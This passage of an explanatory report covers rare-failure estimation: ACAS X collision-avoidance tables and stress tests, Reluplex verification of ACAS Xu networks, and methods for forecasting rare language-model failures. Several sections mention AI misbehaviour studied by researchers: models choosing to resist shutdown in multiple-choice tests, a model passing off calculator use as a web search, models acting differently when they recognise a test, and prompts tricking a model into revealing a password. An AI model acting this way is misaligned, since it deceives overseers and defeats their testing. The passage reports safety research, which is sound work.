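or one in a million, from only 6,000 runs. In the ideal case, the random error is about 23%, a precision that would take plain simulation about 18 million runs. The real error is larger because the restarted runs share part of their history.

The method works only if the system approaches failure gradually. The faulty chip of June 1980 made the reported number of incoming missiles jump from zero to 200 or more, so there was no intermediate stage to restart from. An early round can also discard runs heading for a different failure. For example, a run in which two aircraft are still far apart but about to turn sharply towards each other would not be among the closest 100.

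### How ACAS X chooses its advice

TCAS II follows a large set of hand-written rules. It projects each aircraft's current path in a straight line and issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", if the aircraft will soon be too close. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew followed a controller's order to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. The other aircraft was already descending on its own TCAS advisory, which the rules did not allow the system to reverse, and the two collided.

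ACAS X replaces the rules with a table that a computer calculates in advance. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how the designers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built it. They divided the possible situations into as many as 10 million states, each a combination of positions and speeds. They set a large cost for a near-collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). Issuing, reversing or strengthening an advisory has a small cost. The computer then finds the cheapest action in each state:

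expected cost of an action = its own cost + sum over next states of P(next state) × lowest expected cost from that state

This formula requires the costs of later states, so the calculation starts at the moment of a possible collision, when those costs are known, and works backwards.

In an invented example, a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an instruction to climb carries a penalty of 10. In one state, the chance of a near-collision is 0.5% without the instruction and 0.1% with it. The expected penalty is 50 for silence and 10 + 10 = 20 for the instruction, so the table entry is "climb". In a safer state, where the chances are 0.05% and 0.01%, the expected penalty is 5 for silence and 11 for the instruction, so the system stays silent.

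This extends the cost-threshold rule from a single decision to a series of them, so the calculation can include the value of waiting. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the best action is sometimes to wait a few seconds to learn which will end up above the other. The delay surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has none.

The table contains only what the designers put into the model. They had not modelled approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft deliberately fly close together, and the 2012 version issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during those approaches. They also had to learn by trial which penalties gave acceptable behaviour. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports nine versions in fifteen months. The first three alerted less often than TCAS but told pilots to climb or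 descend more often. The team then raised the penalty for alerting and added one that grew with the change the pilot would have to make. The final version gave 28% fewer disruptive instructions than TCAS.

### Measured safety and alert rates

To test the table, the designers need far more dangerous encounters than any radar has recorded. They use an encounter model, which is a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come near each other. They fitted it to nine months of US radar data, and it can generate millions of new encounters. In these simulated encounters, TCAS reduced the number of near-collisions to 3.60% of the number with no warning system, and the 2013 version of ACAS X reduced it to 1.48%. ACAS X caused more than half of its remaining near-collisions by moving aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

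*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports results for a later version of ACAS Xa, the ACAS X variant that replaces TCAS on airliners.

| Measure | Test encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | 6 million from the US model | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | 75 million from a second set | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
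| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | 100,000 from a third set | 411 | 187 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 recorded encounters | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversed instructions | 293,101 recorded encounters | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

The alert figures have the advantage of coming from real flights, replayed with each system. But the recordings come from a programme that collects encounters in which TCAS issued an advisory, so they leave out cases in which only ACAS Xa would have alerted. This omission favours ACAS Xa.

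A European test largely removes that objection. The *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), by the European air traffic coordinator EUROCONTROL, used both simulated encounters and recorded ones that triggered an advisory from either system. EUROCONTROL also removed the effect of real TCAS advisories from the flight paths used to build its encounter model. It simulated only the close encounters that would occur in about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer advisories than TCAS II. It was 16% to 24% safer if all pilots obeyed and about 47% safer if one pilot did not.

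ACAS Xa did slightly worse in some situations. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS II prevented more near-collisions when both aircraft had a warning system and their pilots obeyed. ACAS Xa also gave an advisory in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. In the encounters where ACAS Xa gave no advisory, the aircraft were closing very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety.

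### Simulator error

The largest test in the table produced about 27,000 near-collisions with ACAS Xa, so the random error in that rate is probably below 1%. But the measured improvement ranges from 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters. These sets describe different traffic, and choosing between them means judging which is closest to real flying. EUROCONTROL's safety figure also roughly doubles when one pilot ignores the advice. Simulating more encounters would not reduce either uncertainty.

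Simulator error is the difference between the failure rate in the simulator and the rate under real conditions. Testers can measure it for common events such as alerts, because they have many thousands of simulated and real alerts to compare. They have too few real near-collisions to do the same. Estimates of ACAS Xa's alert rate are therefore better supported than estimates of how many collisions it prevents.

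A realistic simulator can also go out of date. EUROCONTROL's radar data came almost entirely from 2015 and 2016, and the model did not include future ways of operating. EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service because real traffic may contain risks the test did not include.

### Adaptive stress testing

A low average failure rate does not tell designers which failures remain. Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, which they received as finished programs whose inner workings they could not inspect. For two aircraft, the search works as follows:

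1. The simulator places the aircraft on courses that are likely to bring them close together.
2. At each step, the search program chooses random events. Here, these are the movements that the pilots make when they are not following an advisory.
3. Each step adds the logarithm of the probability of those events to a score, so unlikely events lower it. At the end, a near-collision earns a fixed reward. If there was none, the program subtracts the smallest distance between the aircraft.
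4. The search goes back to the most promising sequences and tries different continuations, while still exploring some new ones.
5. After a set number of runs, it returns the sequence with the highest score.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence that ends in a near-collision scores highest. Unsuccessful runs are penalised by distance, so the search can rank them by how close they came.

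Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs for each, and found a near-collision in 18. Plain simulation found none in the same computing time. In one case, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot needed to react, so the instruction to climb, which had been right when the system issued it, took the pilot towards the other aircraft.

The search also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters among three aircraft. In some of these, all three received the same instruction. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs by telling one to go up and the other to go down. With three aircraft, each can receive contradictory messages from the other two. Normally, only one aircraft receives contradictory messages, and it stays level while the others go around it, but here all three received them. The developers already knew of the problem, which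 also affects TCAS, and were working on it.

The 18% and 25% come from encounters that were dangerous from the start, and the search then chose events to make them worse, so neither figure is a failure rate. A sequence's score shows only whether it is more or less likely than another, and there may be many similar sequences that the search never tried. When the search finds no failure, there may be none, or it may have missed one. Lee and colleagues also assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obey after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who disobeys.

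The method can also compare two systems by searching for encounters in which only one fails. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 10 that could lead to a near-collision with ACAS X but not TCAS, and 22 that could lead to one with TCAS but not ACAS X. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time if an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Designers can use such examples to decide whether a change to the cost function is worthwhile.

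### Current use of ACAS X

In September 2018, the US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. The European Union (2025) has allowed airliners to carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS II since 10 March 2025. The International Federation of Airworthiness writes that ACAS X has also entered US airspace. There are also versions for large drones (Xu), small drones (sXu) and helicopters (Xr), according to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*.

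The 2025 collision over Washington has increased the pressure for wider use of ACAS X. The February text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *ALERT Act* (2026) would set up a committee to recommend how to require ACAS Xa on selected aircraft. A March version would also require ACAS Xr on civilian helicopters near the busiest airports (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026). The NTSB recommends requiring ACAS Xr on all helicopters near those airports once the technical standard is ready. House and Senate negotiators agreed on a wider set of safety reforms in November, but had not settled the parts on military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

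### Formal verification of the ACAS Xu networks

Even sophisticated simulation tests one input at a time, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that the system never gives a certain answer for any input in a given range.

ACAS Xu issues instructions for a drone to turn left or right, using a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That may be too large for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. The networks also give answers for all the inputs between the table's entries, and even 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot rule out a dangerous one. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a program that searches for an input that makes a network break a stated rule, or proves that no such input exists.

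Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It gives a score to each of five options: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to either side. The option with the lowest score wins. One rule concerns an aircraft that is directly ahead and flying towards the drone:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead
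- opposite heading, to within about 2 degrees
- drone's speed at least 980 feet per second, and the other aircraft's at least 960

For every input in this region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

The region contains infinitely many inputs, but the network's structure makes it possible to check them without testing each one. Each of its 300 internal units computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of earlier values. The unit is "off" when z is negative and "on" otherwise. Fixing which units are on reduces the whole network to linear equations, and a standard algorithm can then determine whether any input in the region breaks the rule.

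For example, a tiny network takes an input x between 1 and 2 and outputs max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, x − 1.5). The rule to prove is that the output never exceeds 1. The first unit is on for every x in the range, so only the second has to be split into two cases. If it is off, x is at most 1.5 and the output is x − 0.5, which is at most 1. If it is on, the output is (x − 0.5) − (x − 1.5), which equals 1, so the rule holds for every x in the range.

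A network of 300 units that can each be on or off has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check. Reluplex avoids most of them by calculating the range of values each unit can take and splitting a unit into cases only when necessary. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to fix all the others as on or off. The table shows five of the ten rules. Reluplex proved the other five for every network on which they were tested.

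| Rule | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Distant, much slower aircraft: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
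| Large difference in height: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large difference in height after a weak left turn: only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

When a rule is false, the solver provides an input that breaks it. The input that broke the last rule confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

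### What a proof leaves open

A proof is only as useful as its specification, the rule that people chose to prove. Thirty-five networks broke the rule that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option, but the researchers later decided this was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so the rule was at fault. The rule about an approaching aircraft has the opposite weakness, because its proof is valid but covers a moment when the advice hardly matters. At the speeds it covers, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cross the rule's 300-foot range of distances in about 0.15 seconds. They are then less than a second from meeting, and even a strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time.

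None of the ten rules states that the aircraft will not collide. Proving that they will not collide would require a model of how both aircraft move over time, including how they respond to the advice. The Reluplex paper suggests combining its method with earlier work that identified regions in which following an ACAS X table prevents collisions.

A proof about the network also does not show that its inputs are correct. If the other aircraft is 1,700 feet away but the sensor reports 2,000, the reported input lies outside the region that the rule covers. Researchers can partly allow for sensor error by proving that small changes to an input do not affect the advice. For one input, Reluplex showed that the advice was stable if no value changed by more than 0.025 on the network's scale, but not if values could change by 0.05. Such a proof helps only if the sensor's real errors stay within the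 assumed range, and it cannot help with an aircraft the sensor fails to detect.

Rounding is another weakness. Reluplex rounds its numbers as it calculates because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restores its equations if the error exceeds one in a million. According to the paper, this increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct result. The drone's computer also rounds, possibly differently, so an answer very close to the boundary between two options could differ from the one in the proof.

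Solvers can now handle much larger networks. One earlier method handled at most 20 hidden units, while Reluplex handled 300. Newer tools such as alpha-beta-CROWN use graphics processors to estimate the range of every unit, and can handle some networks with millions of internal numbers. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. But as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains, the number of cases can double with each additional unit that has to be split. No known method avoids such growth for every network.

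For an alarm system that works from images, writing the rule may be harder than proving that the system follows it. The ACAS Xu inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so a person can describe a dangerous approach in a few inequalities. Nobody can write inequalities that define which combinations of pixels show a missile. Researchers can take one image of a launch and prove that small changes to its pixels do not change the system's answer, but that proof does not cover a launch that looks different from that image.

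## Forecasting rare failures of language models

Proving that a language model never gives dangerous advice would require defining dangerous advice as precisely as the ACAS Xu rules define an approaching aircraft, and nobody knows how to do that. Developers instead test these models and estimate how often they fail. A test usually contains hundreds or thousands of questions, while a popular model answers billions. By the zero-failure bound, a model that answers 1,000 test questions correctly could still fail up to 3 million times in a billion answers.

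### Why passing a test says little about risk

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so each prompt (the text a user gives the model) has its own probability of causing a failure. One correct answer shows only that this probability is below 100%.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sampled five answers from a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to each of 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. An automated judge found no unsafe answer for 4,923 of the prompts. In a separate run with 150 answers per prompt, 790 of those 4,923, or 16%, produced at least one unsafe answer. The judge agreed with a human reader on only 80% of a sample, so some of the 790 are probably the judge's errors. The overall share of unsafe answers was almost the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%. Five answers per prompt were enough to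 estimate the average failure rate, but not to find the risky prompts.

The 4,923 prompts had identical results in the first run but were not equally risky. A classifier trained on the results of other prompts could partly tell them apart by their wording. The 10% it ranked riskiest contained a quarter of the 790.

A continuous risk score can measure differences in risk between prompts that rarely cause a failure. For a language model, the score can be based on p, the probability that a prompt leads to the failure. When the failure is one particular answer, developers can often calculate p without waiting for the model to produce it, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. For a model that advises a warning centre, p could be the probability that it recommends an alarm after reading a description of a harmless event. A prompt with a p of one in a thousand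 would pass almost any test, as would a prompt with a p of one in a billion. But a developer who finds several prompts at one in a thousand has reason to expect worse ones among the millions not yet tried.

### Extending a line from the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turn this expectation into a number. Their method has five steps:

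1. Draw m test prompts from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use, and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the scores. About one prompt in m should score as high as the top one, two in m as high as the second, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = a × ψ + b.
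5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

Solving the line for the score gives

score = −(ln n + b) ÷ a, and then p = exp(−exp(−score))

Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. The highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow this pattern.

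In an invented example, testers measure p for 1,000 prompts. The tenth highest value is 1 in 100,000 and the highest is 1 in 1,000. For simplicity, the line passes through these two points, which makes a about −4.5 and b about −15.6.

| One prompt in | Score | Probability of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.44 | 0.001% | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.42 | 1.6% | Forecast |
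| 100,000 | −0.91 | 8.3% | Forecast |

If the testers had sampled one answer to each prompt, they would almost certainly have found no failure. From the line, they can still predict that the worst of 100,000 prompts will fail about one time in twelve.

Researchers can use the same line to forecast the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment, which can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 50,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 86%.

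Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers measured the probability that various Claude models would give one specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

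The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5 when the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key term, such as the name of an ingredient, although this test covered fewer prompts. The method also worked on ordinary instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities. In that test, the failure was choosing a harmful option, such as resisting a shutdown, in a multiple-choice question. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average.

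In all these experiments, the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the test set and came from the same source. A forecast for a popular model would have to extend much further, and the model's users may change what they ask.

### Three sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the error can be large even when the test and the deployment draw on the same source. They split it into parts, with a positive error meaning that the forecast is too high:

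forecast error = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + a remainder

The rank term comes from not knowing how rare the highest test scores are. The method treats the top score among 1,000 prompts as a one-in-1,000 event, but it could be a one-in-300 or a one-in-5,000 event. On a logarithmic scale, the top score is on average rarer than the method assumes, so the fitted line usually rises too fast and the forecast tends to be too high. This may be why more of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high than too low. Apart from its scale, the rank term has the same distribution for every model.

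The curvature term depends on the model. If the model's scores rise more slowly than a straight line as prompts get rarer, the forecast is too high, and if they rise faster, it is too low.

The occupancy term arises when the deployment contains rare, risky inputs that the test missed. Suppose that descriptions of sunlight on high clouds make up 1 in 5,000 of the harmless events reported to an AI adviser. A test of 1,000 descriptions has an 82% chance of containing none, while 100,000 descriptions in deployment would contain about 20. If the adviser recommends an alarm for sunlit clouds half the time, the true worst case is at least 50%. If the test contains none, however, the line describes only the other kinds of event and might forecast 8.3%, as in the table above. Measuring the 1,000 test cases perfectly would not help, because none of them is a sunlit cloud.

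The problem also appears with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and counted an answer as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest failure probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which came from two families of open models. In one example, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a forecast for 2,050 others that was about 60 times too low. They chose this example for its large error, but the forecast covered less than ten times as many prompts as the line was fitted to.

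Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each substance from a single instruction, so the prompts were probably much more alike than those of real users. Their accuracy figures are therefore best read as applying to one kind of prompt at a time.

### Training a model to be forecastable

If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model so that its highest scores are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

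A model can also become more predictable by failing more often. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of the failure rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version of the training therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise an input's risk score. An adjustment for one input can still raise another's score because all the scores depend on the same internal numbers, so the researchers also measured the risk afterwards.

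In the first test, a small language model had instructions never to reveal a password, and users tried to trick it into revealing it. The most effective tricks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. In the second test, a program had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and a few layouts were full of traps. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new passwords and layouts.

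| Test | Forecastability training | Training only to reduce failures | Adjusting the forecast, model unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | About 60 | Below 6 | Below 6 |
| Grid | 14 | 15 | 6 |
| Grid, with the forecast also adjusted | 52 | 26 | – |

A 60-fold reduction in squared error means that the typical error became about eight times smaller. The training also reduced the model's highest chance of revealing a password by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as training that aimed only to reduce failures.

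Further analysis of the password game suggests that the main method improved the forecast mostly by pushing the highest scores closer together, which left less room for error, rather than by straightening the line. Schwarzer and Niekum consider this a valid gain but a large change to the model. They also tried a gentler version of the method for developers who want the model to stay almost the same. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 for passwords and 3.2 for the toxic prompts, where the forecast improved in 33 of 40 sets. In the example above, the forecast had been off by a factor of 60, and the gentler version reduced this to a factor of two.

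Training was limited to models with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and most of the language-model scores depended only on the first word of the answer. A model could learn to reveal the password later in its reply, although the researchers found no case of this in 8,064 longer answers from one trained model. Their first training runs on the toxic prompts ruined the models' ordinary replies, so they had to change the procedure.

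The most serious limit for rare alarms is that every new test case was of a kind included in training. A developer who trains an adviser on sets that contain sunlit clouds may get a good forecast for future sets with sunlit clouds, but the results give no evidence that the forecast would also cover a look-alike event that nobody thought to include.

### Importance sampling and fitted distributions

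Another approach is to estimate how often a specified failure occurs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two methods for doing this when the failure is too rare to observe by plain sampling. Both methods require access to the model's internal numbers and an exact description of the inputs. Wu and Hilton tested them on three very small language models and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The "failure" was the model choosing one particular token as the next word.

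The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per recipe to establish the true probabilities. They selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, then allowed each estimation method to run the model only 65,536 times.

The first approach was importance sampling. The program calculates which input tokens push the model towards the target token, then generates inputs that contain more of them. A simple version adjusts each position separately. A second version changes one token at a time and takes the whole text into account, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The simple version did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

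The other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The more successful version takes the activity just before the last step of each run and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many of these would produce the target token.

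Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. The artificial cases are realistic only if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. For example, if x is equally likely to be 1, 0 or −1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x completely determines x². *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as a source of bias in Wu and Hilton's method and proposes a different way to search the same internal activity.

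Importance sampling misses failures when its search cannot find inputs that cause them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero, although it is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. The search would have a similar problem with a model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase.

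The experiment was also far from real use, because people do not write random strings, and a developer worried about a single word could block it. Later methods estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports that one of these methods, which steers the model's internal activity towards harmful answers, needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling at probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The paper also presents an alternative that retrains the model's weights to make the failure common and needs no examples of the failure to start from.

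### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Developers can see how safety training suppressed a failure by comparing the model before and after training. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026) describes a method that uses this difference to make the failure common again. ALE requires both versions of the model, the probabilities that each assigns to every possible next token, a prompt, and a program that can recognise the failure.

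In the amplification step, they combine the two versions:

log-probability of a token = log p(before) + α × [log p(before) − log p(after)] + a constant

Setting α to −1 gives the safety-trained model, and 0 gives the original. Higher values reverse the safety training further, until the failure becomes common.

Next, they find a value of α at which the failure is frequent enough to count but not so frequent that its rate is levelling off. They do this by measuring how far the amplified model's choice of words has moved from the original's, so nobody has to judge any answers yet.

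In the last step, they sample 1,024 answers at that value and count the failures. The token probabilities of the failed answers also show how fast the failure rate changes with α. If the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line, then

estimated rate = measured rate × exp[slope × (target α − chosen α)]

One test asked a model to write a program that compares two secret values without revealing anything through its running time. An ordinary comparison counts as a failure. At α = 4.5, the amplified model failed 124 times in 1,024, or 12.1%. If the slope were 1.6, the estimate for the safety-trained model would be 0.121 × exp(1.6 × −5.5), or about 1.8 failures per 100,000 answers. If the slope were 1.8, the estimate would be about 0.6 per 100,000. A small error in the slope changes the estimate threefold because the line is extended by 5.5 units of α.

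Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. The smallest rates were around 1 in 100,000, and measuring rates that low by direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of answers. A competing importance-sampling method was slightly more accurate on short pieces of code but needed about four times as many labelled answers.

Amplification can miss some forms of a failure. In longer programs, the same security flaw can take several forms, and the amplified model did not always write the ones that the safety-trained model wrote. The table gives four examples. Its second column shows the share of real failures whose program also appeared in the amplified sample. A ratio of 1 would be a perfect estimate.

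| Failures per 100,000, by direct count | Forms covered | ALE estimate ÷ direct count | Importance sampling from the same answers ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

When coverage was poor, importance sampling could be wrong by a factor of nearly 100. ALE was less affected because it relies on the trend rather than on having sampled each form, but the line it fitted was sometimes wrong too. Developers cannot calculate the coverage without the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

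So far, Reichherzer and colleagues have tested ALE only on one model with 8 billion parameters, using fixed prompts and short programs. ALE estimates how often a predefined failure occurs, so it would not reveal an unexpected one. It could estimate how often a safety-trained adviser still recommends an alarm when given one particular description of a false alarm, but it could not find the descriptions that would mislead the adviser.

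### OpenAI's replay of past conversations

OpenAI's method can find failures that nobody has defined in advance, provided that they are fairly common. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
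2. Let the new model write the next answer.
3. Search these answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count the known kinds with automated graders, and use the shares as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lies about tool use. The paper describes the forecasts as pre-registered. It adds that they included a software change made after GPT-5.4's release, but before the team looked at the results it had set aside for comparison. The exercise resembles Chan's proposal to score developers on their predictions, although here the developer also did the scoring.

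Across the versions tested, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For the kinds of content that OpenAI also covered with a standard test built from difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the standard test.

Williams and colleagues had expected their forecast to beat the much simpler assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it, but its average score was no better. It was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including eight of the 11 whose rate changed by at least half. Many rates had hardly changed, and in those cases the replay mainly added its own errors. Since a developer does not know beforehand which rates will change, the method is most useful as a warning of large changes.

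The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Large errors remained even when the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause.

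Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of standard tests.

Outsiders can try the method on public data, but the forecasts are less accurate. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with public conversations from WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

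The replay cannot measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. To measure rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest adding extra risky conversations and correcting the estimate for them, as in importance sampling, but they have not yet done so. They also warn that old conversations may not contain the situations in which a new ability becomes dangerous.

A warning centre could use the same idea by running recorded signals through new software before switching to it. As in ordinary operation, the centre would learn a lot about false alarms but nothing about missed attacks.

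### Estimates from a network's internals

Importance sampling needs inputs that cause the failure, and a replay finds a failure only if it occurs in the sample. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. The group is particularly worried about a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Testers might never catch such a model, but its internal structure might still show that it could cause harm.

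The group's example is a detector that reports a catastrophe only if a model's output is too large in 20 specific directions at once. Researchers might find, for each direction, an internal feature that makes the output large and is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

Sampling cannot measure a probability this small. But the calculation assumes that the 20 features activate independently, an assumption that failed for the five detections in 1983, which all came from one cloud field. If one unusual situation activates all 20 features and occurs once in a million inputs, the true probability is about one in a million. To estimate it correctly, the method would have to find the connection between the features inside the network.

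In one version of the proposal, researchers describe the network's inputs by their averages and by how they vary together, calculate how the first layer changes that description, and repeat this for each layer up to the output. They then use the final description to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The simplest form assumes that the values in every layer follow a bell curve, which is inaccurate in real networks. The proposal also requires a reliable automatic detector of catastrophes, which the group does not know how to build. In 2024, the group admitted that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

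By May 2026 the group had a clear success in a simplified setting. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple, untrained networks with random weights and random inputs from a known distribution. Their method tracks the averages of values, how the values vary together, and how their distribution departs from a bell curve. They proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers, the method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy if the layers are wide enough.

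They also tested it on rare events, defined as an internal value above a fixed limit. Using the computing time needed for about 5,700 samples, the method had a typical error below 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. Plain sampling would probably not have produced any such event in that time. The method remained better than the alternatives down to probabilities of roughly 1 in 50 million.

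The advantage shrank in deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Training is the larger obstacle because it creates structure in the network that the calculation for random numbers ignores. Wu and colleagues think handling it will probably require a record of how the network changed during training. They also need a precise mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for a board game or a physical simulation but not for the messages people write to a language model.

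## How language models respond to simulated crises

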